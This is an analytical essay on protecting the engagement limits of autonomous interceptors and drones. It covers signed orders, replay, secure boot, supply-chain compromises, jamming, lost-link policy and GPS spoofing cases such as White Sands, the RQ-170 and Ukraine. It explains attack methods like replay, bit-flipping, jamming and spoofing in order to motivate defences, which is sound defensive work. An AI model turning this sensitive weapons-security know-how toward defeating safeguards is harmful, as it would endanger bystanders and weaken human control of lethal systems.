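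The order number protects against replay, in which an adversary resends a recorded order. At 14:10 the commander learns that a medical aircraft will pass 4 km from the base, and sends order 43, which reduces the radius to 3 km. An adversary who recorded order 42 now resends it. The signature is genuine, the commander had the authority, the address is right and the window is open until 14:30. The interceptor can detect the replay only because 42 is lower than 43. It must keep the highest order number it has accepted in memory that survives a loss of power. If the count returned to zero at every restart, all old orders would look new. An abort needs a number too, so that nobody can revive a cancelled order by resending it.

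If the adversary jams order 43, none of the checks helps. The old radius stays in force, as it would if the order arrived corrupted, but the interceptor raises no alert because it has no sign that a newer order exists. Signatures can therefore guarantee that the commander issued the limits, but not that the limits are still current. A shorter window reduces the danger: if the commander had to renew the order every five minutes, an outdated radius could last at most five minutes. However, five minutes of jamming would also disarm the base. The interceptor can also return a signed receipt for each order, so that if none arrives, the commander knows to use another link or telephone the crew.

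### Software, models and target libraries

Authenticated limits are useless if an intruder can replace the program that checks them. Russian developers demonstrated this with "1001", modified firmware (built-in software) for consumer drones from the Chinese company DJI. According to an account published by Tufts University, it removed no-fly zones and restrictions on height and distance, and disabled the signal that lets detectors identify the drones. The developers claimed that about 200,000 drones had received it by March 2025. DJI had set the limits, but the people holding the drones could replace the software that enforced them, and an enemy who captures an interceptor is in a similar position.

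Secure boot is the usual defence. When the interceptor starts, the processor first runs a small program that the chip's maker has built in permanently. This program uses a stored public key to check the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the operating system in the same way, and the operating system checks the decision software. If a signature is invalid, the interceptor loads a protected backup copy or does not start. Secure boot checks software only as it loads, so it does not detect an intruder who changes the memory of a running system. It also does not detect flaws in genuine software.

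Updates need much the same checks as orders. The interceptor verifies that the signature is valid, that the signer is allowed to change this component and that the update is for this model of weapon. It also has to reject old versions. If version 8 corrects a security flaw in version 7, an adversary could bring the flaw back by reinstalling version 7, which still has a valid signature. To prevent this, the processor records the lowest acceptable version in a counter that can only go up. However, this also stops a crew from returning to version 7 if version 8 is unreliable. The manufacturer has to sign version 7's code again as version 9, preferably with the flaw corrected.

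An adversary can also keep the weapon on version 7 indefinitely by blocking updates. The supplier can help the crew detect this by regularly signing a statement that names the latest version and expires after, say, a week. If a statement expires and no new one has arrived, the crew knows something is wrong.

The target recognition model needs the same protection as the program. It consists largely of millions of numbers, called weights. An intruder who alters some of them can change which objects the model labels as fixed-wing drones, and a programmer who inspected the decision software would find nothing wrong. Target libraries, like the one the Harpy uses to recognise radars, also need this protection.

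Signing each file separately does not prevent genuine files from being used in a dangerous combination. A library for an exercise, for example, might list the base's own surveillance drones as targets. Engineers can prevent such mismatches with a manifest, a signed list of the exact software version, weights and library that testers approved together. The interceptor hashes each file and will not operate if any hash differs from the one in the manifest. This check confirms that the files are the ones testers approved, but if someone had already poisoned the training data, the testers approved a corrupted model.

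### Permissive action links

The best-known precedent for releasing a weapon by code is the permissive action link, a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters the right code. In 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe and found American nuclear bombs mounted on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent an unauthorised take-off. In June 1962 President Kennedy approved permissive action links for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. Higher commanders held the codes, so the troops or allies who had the weapons could not use them on their own. Later versions used longer codes and disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

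These locks control only whether the weapon can be armed. They do not restrict the target, the area or the time, so an officer who has received the code can use it for a purpose the president never approved. The interceptor's signed order contains these limits as well as the permission. It grants permission in advance because a crew with 100 seconds to respond has no time to request a code from a distant headquarters.

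With permissive action links, too, preventing unauthorised use conflicted with ensuring that the weapon worked when needed. American ballistic missile submarines went without the links for decades, partly because an attack might destroy the means of sending a code to a submerged crew. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had set the unlock code of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this, but if Blair was right, the lock gave almost no protection against unauthorised use.

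### Stolen keys and captured weapons

A signature shows which key signed an order, but not who used the key. The commander's private key is therefore more valuable to an adversary than the interceptor. Engineers can keep the key in a chip that calculates signatures internally and never outputs the key. A thief who takes the device then cannot copy the key, but can sign orders for as long as they have the device and can unlock it. Headquarters can revoke the commander's certificate, but an interceptor that is out of contact will not receive the revocation. Certificates that expire after a day limit the damage, but they must be renewed daily.

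A captured interceptor should contain no secret that works against other weapons. Its copy of the headquarters' public key is harmless to read. But an enemy who could overwrite that key with their own could give the weapon any limits they wanted, so the key belongs in memory that nobody can rewrite. The interceptor also has a private key for signing receipts. An enemy who extracts it could falsely confirm that this interceptor had received an order, which is a reason to give every weapon its own private key.

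Anti-tamper hardware makes it harder to extract keys from a captured weapon. A mesh of fine wires may surround the chip, so that drilling through the casing breaks a circuit and erases the keys. Sensors can also trigger erasure when they detect light, extreme cold or an unusual voltage. If the sensors are too sensitive, a hard knock during transport could erase the keys and disable a working weapon. A well-equipped laboratory with many captured samples may get past the protection eventually, so anti-tamper hardware mainly gives the weapon's operators time to replace the keys.

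Cheap drones make this harder, because armies lose them in large numbers. Suppose an army puts the same secret key in 10,000 drones, the enemy captures 300 of them, and each capture gives a 1 per cent chance of extracting the key. The enemy then has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of obtaining the key, which would expose every remaining drone. If each drone had its own key, the enemy would obtain about three keys, each useful against only one drone.

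Individual keys are easy to compute but laborious to administer. Someone has to load them, record which unit has which drone, and revoke lost keys during a battle. Soldiers also work around security that slows them down. An early version of one US Army tablet program made troops in moving vehicles repeatedly enter long passwords while wearing combat gloves, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Commanders had the vendors redesign it so that soldiers log in once. This is more practical, but a captured tablet may still be logged in.

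### Insiders and two-person approval

A malicious order from an insider can pass all five checks, because the insider has a genuine key and authority. The certificate limits the harm, because a commander who may grant at most 5 km cannot order 50 km. Requiring two people to sign reduces the risk further, since a rogue commander then needs an accomplice or a stolen second key.

Two signatures take longer to collect than one, so it makes sense to require them only for changes that permit more force. If the new limits lie within the old ones, *S(c*new*)* ⊆ *S(c*old*)*, a single signature could be enough. The commander alone could then reduce the radius from 5 km to 3 km, but would need a second officer to restore it. One person should always be able to abort.

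Two-person approval fails if both people rely on the same compromised screen. An intruder who controls the console could make it display 5 km while submitting 50 km for signature, and two honest officers would sign the wrong order. Each signing device therefore needs its own display, independent of the console, that shows the order it is about to sign.

### The Army's memo on a battlefield network

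The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, shows what can happen when developers add such controls late. The defence company Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including the data company Palantir. Anduril says soldiers used the prototype to fire 26 live howitzer missions at Fort Carson, Colorado.

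In an internal memo on 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, called it "very high risk". According to *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, he found that any authorised user could open all applications and data, whatever their clearance or need, and that no log recorded what they did. The system also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One contained 25 high-severity vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still to be assessed. Chiulli concluded that "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure". According to Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Chiulli also saw "a rush to get capabilities into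 the system" without oversight.

The number of vulnerabilities is hard to interpret because the Army had not yet established how many an adversary could use. The findings on access and logging matter more for engagement limits. A network that treats all its users alike cannot perform the second check, which is whether a signer may grant particular limits. Without logs, investigators could not trace an insider's actions. However, the reported findings concern data and applications, and do not include a forged order to a gun.

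Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that the company had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which could be true but would not answer the criticism of user access and other companies' applications. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the review had helped the programme office and the vendor rank the vulnerabilities and "put mitigations in place" (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

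The Army continued the programme. In June 2026 it chose Anduril, with Palantir, to lead the system's common data layer, according to Breaking Defense (2026). By August the system had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Army officials told Axios that every application now undergoes code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it is used, and that the Army had excluded vendors that could not meet its security requirements. During a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. These are substantial improvements on what Chiulli described, although the account comes from the officials running the programme.

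### When the supplier is compromised

All these checks assume that the supplier signs only safe software. In 2020 the American software company SolarWinds found that intruders had inserted malicious code into one of its products while the company was building it. SolarWinds had then signed the product and sent it to thousands of customers, whose computers correctly verified the signature.

In late October 2026, the German drone manufacturer Quantum Systems discovered that intruders had entered its network and placed malicious software on an internal update server. They had disguised it as an update for Qbase, the program that crews use on the ground to plan drone missions. The company's Vector reconnaissance drone is used in Ukraine and by the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr. The malicious software spread to servers of the Bundeswehr and other customers, where an inspection detected it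 before it reached any drone, according to Militarnyi's *Cyberattack on Quantum Systems* (2026). Fadda (2026), in *L'aggiornamento che non doveva arrivare*, writes that staff became suspicious because they were not expecting an update, and that it is unclear how many customers installed the file.

The Bundeswehr grounded all its Quantum Systems drones as a precaution, and the company missed a military exercise. The company said it had contained the threat and that the fleet was ready for use again, WinFuture's *Cyberangriff auf Quantum Systems* (2026) reported on 13 November. Nobody had publicly identified the attackers by then. Military counter-intelligence, the domestic intelligence service and the federal cybersecurity agency were involved, and Rhein-Zeitung's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Quantum* (2026) reported a criminal investigation.

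Neither Militarnyi nor WinFuture reports whether the false update had a valid signature. Customers' computers could have rejected an update without one automatically, so that case would support stricter checking. If the signature was valid, the inspection was the only protection for the crews' planning software. Either way, the attack was serious even though it never reached a drone. Planning software handles a mission before anyone signs it, so on an armed system a compromised version could prepare false limits for an honest commander to approve. The attackers also grounded a whole fleet, because every drone depended on the same supplier.

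Other suppliers have also had security incidents. In July 2025 intruders breached the servers that distribute the Russian "1001" firmware, displayed false messages on the terminals that install it and then disabled the system. The developers said the firmware was intact but advised operators to disconnect their terminals, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. A year later CubePilot, an Australian company whose guidance hardware goes to Ukraine, took systems offline after an incident that was under investigation, according to Cyber Daily's *Aussie unmanned systems firm CubePilot boss warns of ‘security incident’* (2026). Nobody has confirmed any tampering with its products.

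A supplier can reduce the danger by keeping its signing key on a device that is not connected to the update server, so that an intruder on the server can replace files but not sign them. This would not have helped SolarWinds, which signed the malicious code itself. A reproducible build addresses that problem by having the supplier and an independent team compile the same source code on separate computers and compare the hashes of the resulting programs. If the hashes differ, someone may have tampered with one of the computers. The military can also add its own signature after testing and set its weapons to require both signatures.

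Buyers also need to know what is inside a product. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, lists a program's components, their versions and their suppliers. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used navigation library, the base can search the list and learn within minutes whether its interceptors use that library. For hardware, component provenance records who made each chip and who handled it on the way to the factory. The Department of Defense (2025) stated in a July memo that it would not buy hardware or software open to foreign adversaries' influence if this put missions at risk. Such a rule can exclude a suspect manufacturer but offers little protection when intruders break into a trusted one.

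Suppliers now also use AI to write code, so buyers have more to trace. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Developers must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software, and include this record with the evidence about the software's components. The military can use the record to find affected programs if one of those models turns out to insert a particular flaw, but, like an SBOM, it helps only after someone has found the problem.

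## Radio links and what a weapon does when cut off

A signature stops an adversary from forging an order, but it doesn't ensure that genuine orders arrive. The link carries orders and aborts from the operator to the weapon, and returns video and status reports, such as the weapon's position and remaining ammunition. An adversary can intercept these signals, jam them or send false ones.

| Data | Interception | Jamming | False messages |
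|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | The adversary learns the limits and can avoid them | Old limits stay in force until they expire | The weapon may apply limits that nobody authorised |
| Abort | The adversary learns that the operator has stopped the weapon | The weapon may fire after a person has told it to stop | The weapon stops defending the base |
| Status | The adversary learns where the weapon is and when it runs out of ammunition | The operator does not know what the weapon is doing | The operator may trust a weapon that has failed |
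| Video | The adversary sees what the weapon is watching | The operator cannot check targets | The operator may approve a wrong shot or fail to stop it |

### Encryption and the Predator video

Encryption defends against interception. In one common method, the console and the weapon share a secret key, from which both generate the same long sequence of random-looking bits. Suppose the console needs to send a radius of 5 km, which is 0101 in binary, and the next four bits of the sequence are 0110. The console sends a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they agree, which gives 0011. The weapon compares 0011 with 0110 in the same way and recovers 0101. Anyone without the key sees only 0011, which could stand for any radius from 0 to 15 km.

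An adversary can change a message encrypted this way without being able to read it. If the adversary flips the first bit in transit, the weapon receives 1011 and decodes it as 1101, a radius of 13 km. An encrypted link therefore still needs signatures or a similar check. Encryption also does not hide the fact that someone is transmitting, and an adversary can use the radio signal to locate the operator.

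In the best-known case of interception, insurgents in Iraq watched live video from the American Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft that can carry missiles. US officials confirmed this in December 2009. According to HeraldNet's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy videos, Pentagon says*, the video link was unprotected, so the insurgents could intercept it with commercial software that cost as little as $25.95. A senior defence official said there was no evidence that they had jammed the aircraft's signals or taken control of it. Dale Meyerrose, a former chief information officer of the US intelligence community, compared them to criminals listening to a police scanner.

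The insurgents could learn which buildings and roads the military was watching, and so when to move. That could ruin a mission, but it did not change where a Predator flew or what it fired at. The weakness in the video link did not by itself give the insurgents control, but the lack of evidence of a takeover does not prove that the control link was secure.

The military had known about the weakness for more than a decade but had assumed that adversaries could not exploit it. Unencrypted video also had practical advantages. Computerwoche's *Unencrypted drone video advantageous to U.S. military, despite risks* explained that the video was unclassified, so people could watch it without special clearance, and that it lost its value quickly. Adding encryption later was slow because the military had to upgrade at least 600 aircraft and thousands of ground stations.

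### How jamming works

A jammer has to be stronger than the genuine signal at the receiver, and radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the operator transmits with power *P*ₛ from a distance *d*ₛ, and the jammer with power *P*ⱼ from a distance *d*ⱼ, the ratio of jamming to signal at the weapon is roughly

(*P*ⱼ / *P*ₛ) × (*d*ₛ / *d*ⱼ)².

Suppose the operator transmits one watt from 5 km away and a jammer transmits a tenth of a watt from 500 m away. The jammer's signal arrives 0.1 × 10² = 10 times as strong as the operator's, despite its weaker transmitter. Hills, buildings and directional antennas change this ratio, but distance still matters a great deal.

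Frequency hopping is a common defence against jamming. The operator's radio and the weapon's radio jump among, say, 100 channels in a secret order. Without that order, a jammer has to spread its power over all 100, which reduces the ratio of jamming power to signal power from 10 to 0.1. If the weapon then flies to within 50 m of the jammer, the ratio rises to 10 again. A weapon attacking a target protected by a nearby jammer is therefore most likely to lose its link just before it strikes.

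Jamming can also affect only one direction of the link. A jammer near the weapon drowns out the signals the weapon receives, including the abort command, but may be too weak at the operator's antenna to block the weapon's video. The operator could then see an engagement clearly but be unable to stop it. The absence of the weapon's signed receipts would warn them.

### Five responses to a lost link

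The weapon also has to detect when its link has failed. The console can send a short signed message every second, and the weapon can treat the link as lost when several in a row are missing. Suppose ordinary interference destroys one message in 20 at random. If the weapon waits for three missing messages, it will raise a false alarm about once every 2 hours and 20 minutes. Waiting for five reduces that to about once every 39 days. The extra two seconds let an attacking drone at 180 km/h fly another 100 m, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

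The weapon's next action should depend on what an adversary would gain by causing the failure. Suppose the base's launcher fires small drones that ram their targets, and an enemy jams its link ten minutes into the 30-minute window.

| Response | What the interceptor does | What the adversary gains |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Drones in flight break off and fly home | Their targets escape |
| Loiter | Drones in flight circle and wait for the link | Time, while the drones' batteries run down |
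| Disarm | The launcher locks and drones in flight make their warheads safe | An undefended base for as long as the jamming lasts |
| Continue to a selected target | Drones in flight finish their engagements, but the launcher fires no more | Nobody can call off those shots, and later attackers get through |
| Select a new target | The launcher keeps firing at whatever meets the stored limits | Nobody can stop the weapon for up to 20 minutes |

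Returning and loitering suit a reconnaissance aircraft with hours of fuel. They are poor choices for the interceptor, because an attacker crosses the whole defended area in 100 seconds. Disarming is safest for bystanders, but an enemy could exploit it by jamming the link just before each wave of drones.

If the interceptor selects new targets, jamming no longer disarms it. But an enemy could block the abort command while a friendly aircraft that resembles a fixed-wing drone is returning to the base.

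As a compromise, the commander can sign tighter limits in advance for use when the weapon has no link. If *f* denotes these limits and *c* the normal ones, *S(f)* must lie within *S(c)*. The interceptor might finish the engagements it has begun, then fire only at drones within 2 km and for no more than five minutes. That area is 16 per cent of the original, so far fewer friendly aircraft would be at risk, and the interceptor could still fire at drones about to hit the base. Beside a busy airport, even 2 km might be too much, and disarming would be better.

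The launcher doesn't move, so the base can also avoid much of the problem by connecting it to the console with a buried cable and posting a soldier beside it with an off switch. American policy once assumed a similar arrangement. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version of the directive on autonomy, pointed out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that it exempted supervised base defences from senior review only if they were in the same place as people, who could shut them down by hand. The 2023 version dropped this condition for networked defences, which Scharre noted expanded the set of permitted weapons. The change also made the remote abort more important, because there may be nobody near the switch.

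### Rules for lost communications

Under the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, if communications degraded or failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform was not to select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. It could still finish an attack on a target that a person had chosen.

The 2023 directive omits the clause, but this changes less than it appears to. Under the 2012 directive, a weapon had to satisfy the clause to avoid senior review, so a drone that chose new targets when cut off needed senior approval. Under the 2023 text, a weapon with any autonomous mode needs that approval unless another exemption applies. Neither version outright forbids a weapon that chooses new targets when cut off, and both rely on the senior review to catch a bad design. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo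 that review (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

The 2023 directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon may still restrict the interceptor. Such a weapon must let operators intervene and terminate engagements, "including in the event of a weapon system failure", and the Department of Defense lists jamming among the causes of failure. A weapon that keeps choosing targets while its operators cannot reach it arguably does not meet this definition and so should lose its exemption from senior review, though the directive does not state this.

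U.S. Senator Schiff's HALO Act would restore the 2012 clause as law and extend it to autonomous weapons. If a weapon on an uncrewed platform loses its link, the bill would bar it from selecting and engaging individual targets, specific groups, or "general classes or specific types of targets" that an authorised operator has not previously selected.

The mention of classes makes the clause ambiguous. The base's commander selected a class, fixed-wing drones, but nobody selected the particular drone that appears after the link fails. If each target needs prior selection, the interceptor may attack only targets that a person chose before the link failed. If choosing the class is enough, the clause hardly restricts the interceptor, since an autonomous weapon normally works from a class that people chose beforehand. The first reading fits the clause's purpose better, but a manufacturer would prefer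 the second. The bill's definitions also leave unclear whether a launcher on the ground is an "unmanned platform" and how poor a link must be to count as degraded.

The bill's exemption for fast-acting weapons that are unlikely to hurt anyone could free the interceptor from this rule, but its exemption for base defences would not.

The military objection to such a rule is that an enemy could disable an expensive fleet with a cheap jammer, while an opponent who ignored the rule would not have this weakness. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which calls for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal engagements, accepts that autonomy has value where communications fail. The objection is strong for air defence, where new targets keep arriving. It is weaker for a planned attack on a bridge or a parked aircraft, because a person can select the target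 before launch and the weapon may then continue without a link.

Senator Kelly's bill, as published by the U.S. Congress, requires fail-safe mechanisms for manual control when a weapon is jammed, spoofed or under attack, "when appropriate given system design". Manual control of a remote weapon usually needs the same link that the enemy has jammed, so the provision would help mainly where someone is near the weapon or has a second way to reach it.

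The White House may prefer fewer restrictions. In the June memorandum that ordered the directive's update, it also told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The department is therefore less likely to restore the lost-link clause on its own.

### Jamming, fibre and terminal guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested these choices on a large scale, especially with first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using live video from the nose. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, reported that 60 to 80 per cent of these Ukrainian drones failed to reach their targets. Jamming caused only some of these failures; others were due to pilot error, technical faults and physical defences.

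One response to jamming is the fibre-optic drone, which keeps a human pilot but replaces the radio link with a thin glass fibre. The fibre unwinds as the drone flies and carries the pilot's commands and the video. Radio jammers cannot block it, and the enemy has no control signal to trace. Russia and Ukraine both used these drones widely in 2025, commonly with 10 to 20 km of fibre. The spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and a visible strand on the ground may lead the enemy back to the pilot. But as long as the fibre holds, the pilot can call off the attack until the last moment.

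A drone with automated terminal guidance uses its radio link for most of the flight but does not need it at the end. The pilot marks a target on the video, and software tracks that part of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it. Under the American definitions this is a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person selects the target. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The estimate does not come from a controlled comparison, but an improvement of that size would explain the demand for such guidance. In July 2025 the drone software company Auterion said it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract.

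Ukraine's security service, the SBU, described a similar fallback after it attacked Russian air bases on 1 June 2025. It said that some drones lost their signal and then used AI to complete the mission along a planned route. People had chosen the targets in advance, so the drones apparently continued to those targets rather than looking for new ones.

None of these figures measures how often cut-off drones hit the wrong thing. If a drone flies the last 500 m at 100 km/h without a link, the pilot cannot call it off for 18 seconds. In that time a civilian may walk up to the target, or the software may start following a similar vehicle nearby. A strike could count as a success even if it also killed someone the pilot would have tried to spare.

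### Whether the link is worth keeping

Onboard autonomy removes a link that an enemy can attack, but it also removes the operator's chance to stop the weapon. A rough calculation helps to compare the two. Let *p* be the chance that the weapon is about to make a wrong engagement, *q* the chance that the operator notices and the abort arrives in time, and *r* the chance that an adversary uses the link to cause a wrong engagement. Without a link, the chance of a wrong engagement is *p*. With one, it is about *p*(1 − *q*) + *r*. The link therefore makes the weapon safer if

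*pq* > *r*.

If the weapon is about to make a mistake in one engagement in 500, and the operator would stop half of these, *pq* is 1 in 1,000. The link is worth having if an adversary would exploit it in fewer than one engagement in 1,000. For the interceptor, *q* may be much lower than half, because the operator has only seconds and may see the same false estimate as the software. An adversary can also lower *q* by jamming and raise *r* by finding a new flaw, so values measured on a test range with no adversary aren't enough to decide whether the link is worth having.

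Designers can make *r* smaller without giving up the abort. The crew could load the interceptor's limits through a cable before activation. From then on, the interceptor would accept by radio only an abort or an order whose limits lie within the current ones. A forged message could then disarm the interceptor but not widen its area. The drawback is that nobody could enlarge the area while the interceptor is in flight. The rule about messages also would not stop an intruder from exploiting a flaw in the radio's software to reach other parts of the computer.

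The argument for removing the radio link is therefore strongest when the link can be used to authorize firing. A link that can only be used to restrict force is much less useful to an adversary, and keeping it lets the operator stop a mistake.

### False displays

An abort is useful only if the operator knows when to use it. Before the Predator interceptions became public, at least one American officer worried most that an enemy would alter the video and feed it to commanders. Senior members of the Joint Staff dismissed the concern. Altered video is more dangerous than intercepted video because people act on the false information. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon could select a house, believing it was an enemy position, and the weapon would attack it as instructed.

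Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, is a precedent from outside weapons for deceiving operators with false readings. According to security researcher Ralph Langner's 2013 analysis, one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it interfered with the centrifuges, so the operators saw no reason to intervene.

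The interceptor can guard against such a replay by signing its status reports and video. The console sends a new random number every second, and the interceptor includes this number in its next signed report. An old recording contains the wrong number, so the console rejects it. The screen should then go blank or show a clear warning, because the operator could mistake a frozen picture for a quiet sky. The screen should also show the age of the data. If the video is three seconds old, a drone flying at 180 km/h is 150 m from where it appears to be.

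Signatures show that the picture came from the weapon, but the weapon may be wrong or compromised. According to Arms Control Today, the HALO Act would require real-time feedback on the "quality and sufficiency of the data inputs", and the Senate committee's defence bill would require adequate monitoring data for controllers. Such feedback helps when a camera is dirty or a signal is weak, but much less against deliberate deception, because an intruder who controls the weapon's computer can falsify the quality report too. An operator who has only this screen may not detect the deception, even by watching every engagement carefully.

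## Protecting position and time from false signals

An order can pass every signature check and still lead to a shot outside its limits if the interceptor's position estimate is wrong. To apply a limit such as "within 5 km of the base, until 14:30", the interceptor has to work out its own position and the current time.

Suppose the interceptor calculates that it is 3 km west of its true position. It locates a target by adding the target's measured range and direction to its own position, so every target appears 3 km too far west. This in effect shifts the circular boundary 3 km east. A light aircraft 7 km east of the base then appears to be at 4 km, inside the boundary. An attacking drone 3 km to the west appears to be at 6 km, so the interceptor does not engage it.

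A false time does similar damage. If the clock is an hour slow, a window that should close at 14:30 stays open until 15:30. An adversary who set the clock back a day might also be able to replay an order they intercepted the day before.

### How satellite positioning works

The American Global Positioning System (GPS) has about 30 satellites. Each carries atomic clocks and continually broadcasts the time and details of its orbit. Radio signals travel about 300 m in a microsecond, so a receiver can use a signal's delay to calculate its distance from a satellite. A signal that took 70 milliseconds, for example, came from 21,000 km away. Three such distances would fix the receiver's position if its own clock were perfect, but the clock is cheap, and an error of one microsecond changes every distance by 300 m. The receiver therefore treats its clock error as a fourth unknown and uses a fourth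 satellite to solve for it. Because the receiver gets both its position and the correct time from these signals, false signals can corrupt both.

The receiver measures the delay by lining up the incoming signal with its own copy of a pattern of ones and zeros unique to each satellite. The civil patterns are public so that any phone can use them. University of Texas researchers explained in Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace* that the civil signal has no encryption or authentication, which makes it possible to substitute a fake. The signals reach the ground at only roughly a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt, so even a weak transmitter nearby can overpower them.

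Jamming these signals leaves the receiver without a position. The weapon can detect this and respond as its designers chose, much as it does when it loses its command link. Under spoofing, the receiver keeps reporting a position that looks precise but is false, so the software has no obvious reason to hold fire. Jamming is less dangerous to bystanders than spoofing, unless the designers programmed the weapon to fall back on a source that is easier to deceive.

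### The White Sands test

The best public evidence that spoofing can move an aircraft comes from a test on 19 June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the test, which the University of Texas team carried out at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The team used an unmodified helicopter drone about 1.5 m long, of a type that police forces used. It hovered about 18 m above the ground under its own autopilot, with a safety pilot ready to take over. The team broadcast false civil GPS signals from a hilltop 620 m away, and the drone's receiver accepted them in place of the real ones. The drone's software calculated that it was drifting, so the autopilot flew it the opposite way to compensate.

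The team gained short-term control in all three dimensions. In the last three demonstrations they forced the drone downwards, although it measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the GPS height. Its software still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the height between altimeter readings, which let the false data in. An independent sensor therefore gives only partial protection if the software combines its readings with those of a sensor that an adversary controls.

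In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014) analyzed what makes it possible to capture a drone and how much control capture gives, including when the drone's software compares GPS with other sensors. They counted a drone as captured once the spoofer could eventually dictate the position and velocity that the drone estimated for itself. Their analysis and simulations indicated that a captured drone might fly far from its planned route without raising an alarm. In the field, they achieved only "rudimentary control", and the navigation errors became so large that the drone could not recover and crashed.

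Fine control was hard because the spoofer had to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and anticipate how its autopilot would react. Shepard and his co-authors judged that making a drone crash was easy by comparison. An adversary does not need fine control to defeat a 5 km engagement boundary, because a position error of a few kilometres in roughly the right direction is enough. But the test involved one civilian drone, hovering at close range with a civil receiver, so it is weak evidence about a military weapon with encrypted signals.

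### The RQ-170 dispute

Iran says it did something much harder in December 2011, when it obtained an RQ-170 Sentinel, a CIA-operated stealth surveillance drone, with little visible damage. The most detailed version of its account, in the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, comes from an unnamed engineer who was working on the captured drone's systems. The engineer said that Iranian specialists cut the drone's communications, which made it switch to autopilot, and then supplied false GPS positions so that it landed in Iran as if at its home base in Afghanistan. The engineer attributed the damage to the drone's underside to a difference of a few metres in altitude between the two sites.

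American officials denied this. A Pentagon spokesman, Captain John Kirby, said there was no sign of "hostile activity of any kind", according to Good Morning America. Another official told reporters that the drone had malfunctioned and that "the Iranians had nothing to do with it", the News Tribune reported. The officials gave few details and could not explain at the time how Iran had got the drone intact. Iran Times, relaying a Fox News report, cited a congressional official who blamed an American technical problem. But it also cited a former intelligence official who said the CIA's review had failed to reproduce the malfunction.

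Neither side has published technical evidence that would settle the matter. Shepard and his co-authors, who had reason to take spoofing seriously, called the Iranian claims "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals. Some experts had suggested to them that the drone might have switched to civil signals if Iran jammed the military ones. Other engineers pointed out that the RQ-170 navigated mainly by inertial sensors, which need no outside signal. Iran's claim is possible but unproven. Whichever account is true, the lesson for designers is that a weapon should not switch to an unprotected signal just because it has lost a protected one.

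### Diverted drones in the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced stronger evidence of weapons going astray, and on a much larger scale. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with the Shahed, an Iranian-designed one-way attack drone that it now builds as the Geran. Ukraine tries to disrupt the drones' satellite navigation. By December 2024, its forces could land some of them or push them into Russian or Belarusian airspace, according to an Institute for the Study of War assessment reported by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-run outlet.

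The institute also found that the share of drones "lost" to electronic warfare had risen from 22 to 45 per cent in two months. This appears to compare single nights. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones "lost" due to EW increased to 45%* (2024) and UNITED24 Media report 23 of 105 drones lost on 2 October and 50 of 110 on the night of 1 December. Janes reported that on one night in June 2025 Ukraine's air force counted 440 incoming drones and decoys, of which it said 262 were shot down and 166 lost. A drone can be "lost" because of jamming, spoofing, a fault or an empty tank, so false signals diverted at most 166 that night, and perhaps far fewer.

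When many drones are launched, false signals can divert a dangerous number even if they affect only a small percentage. Russia launched 5,131 Shahed-type drones in December 2025, about 3,065 of them strike drones and the rest decoys, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). If false signals had diverted only 1 per cent of the strike drones, about 30 armed aircraft would have gone somewhere nobody chose that month.

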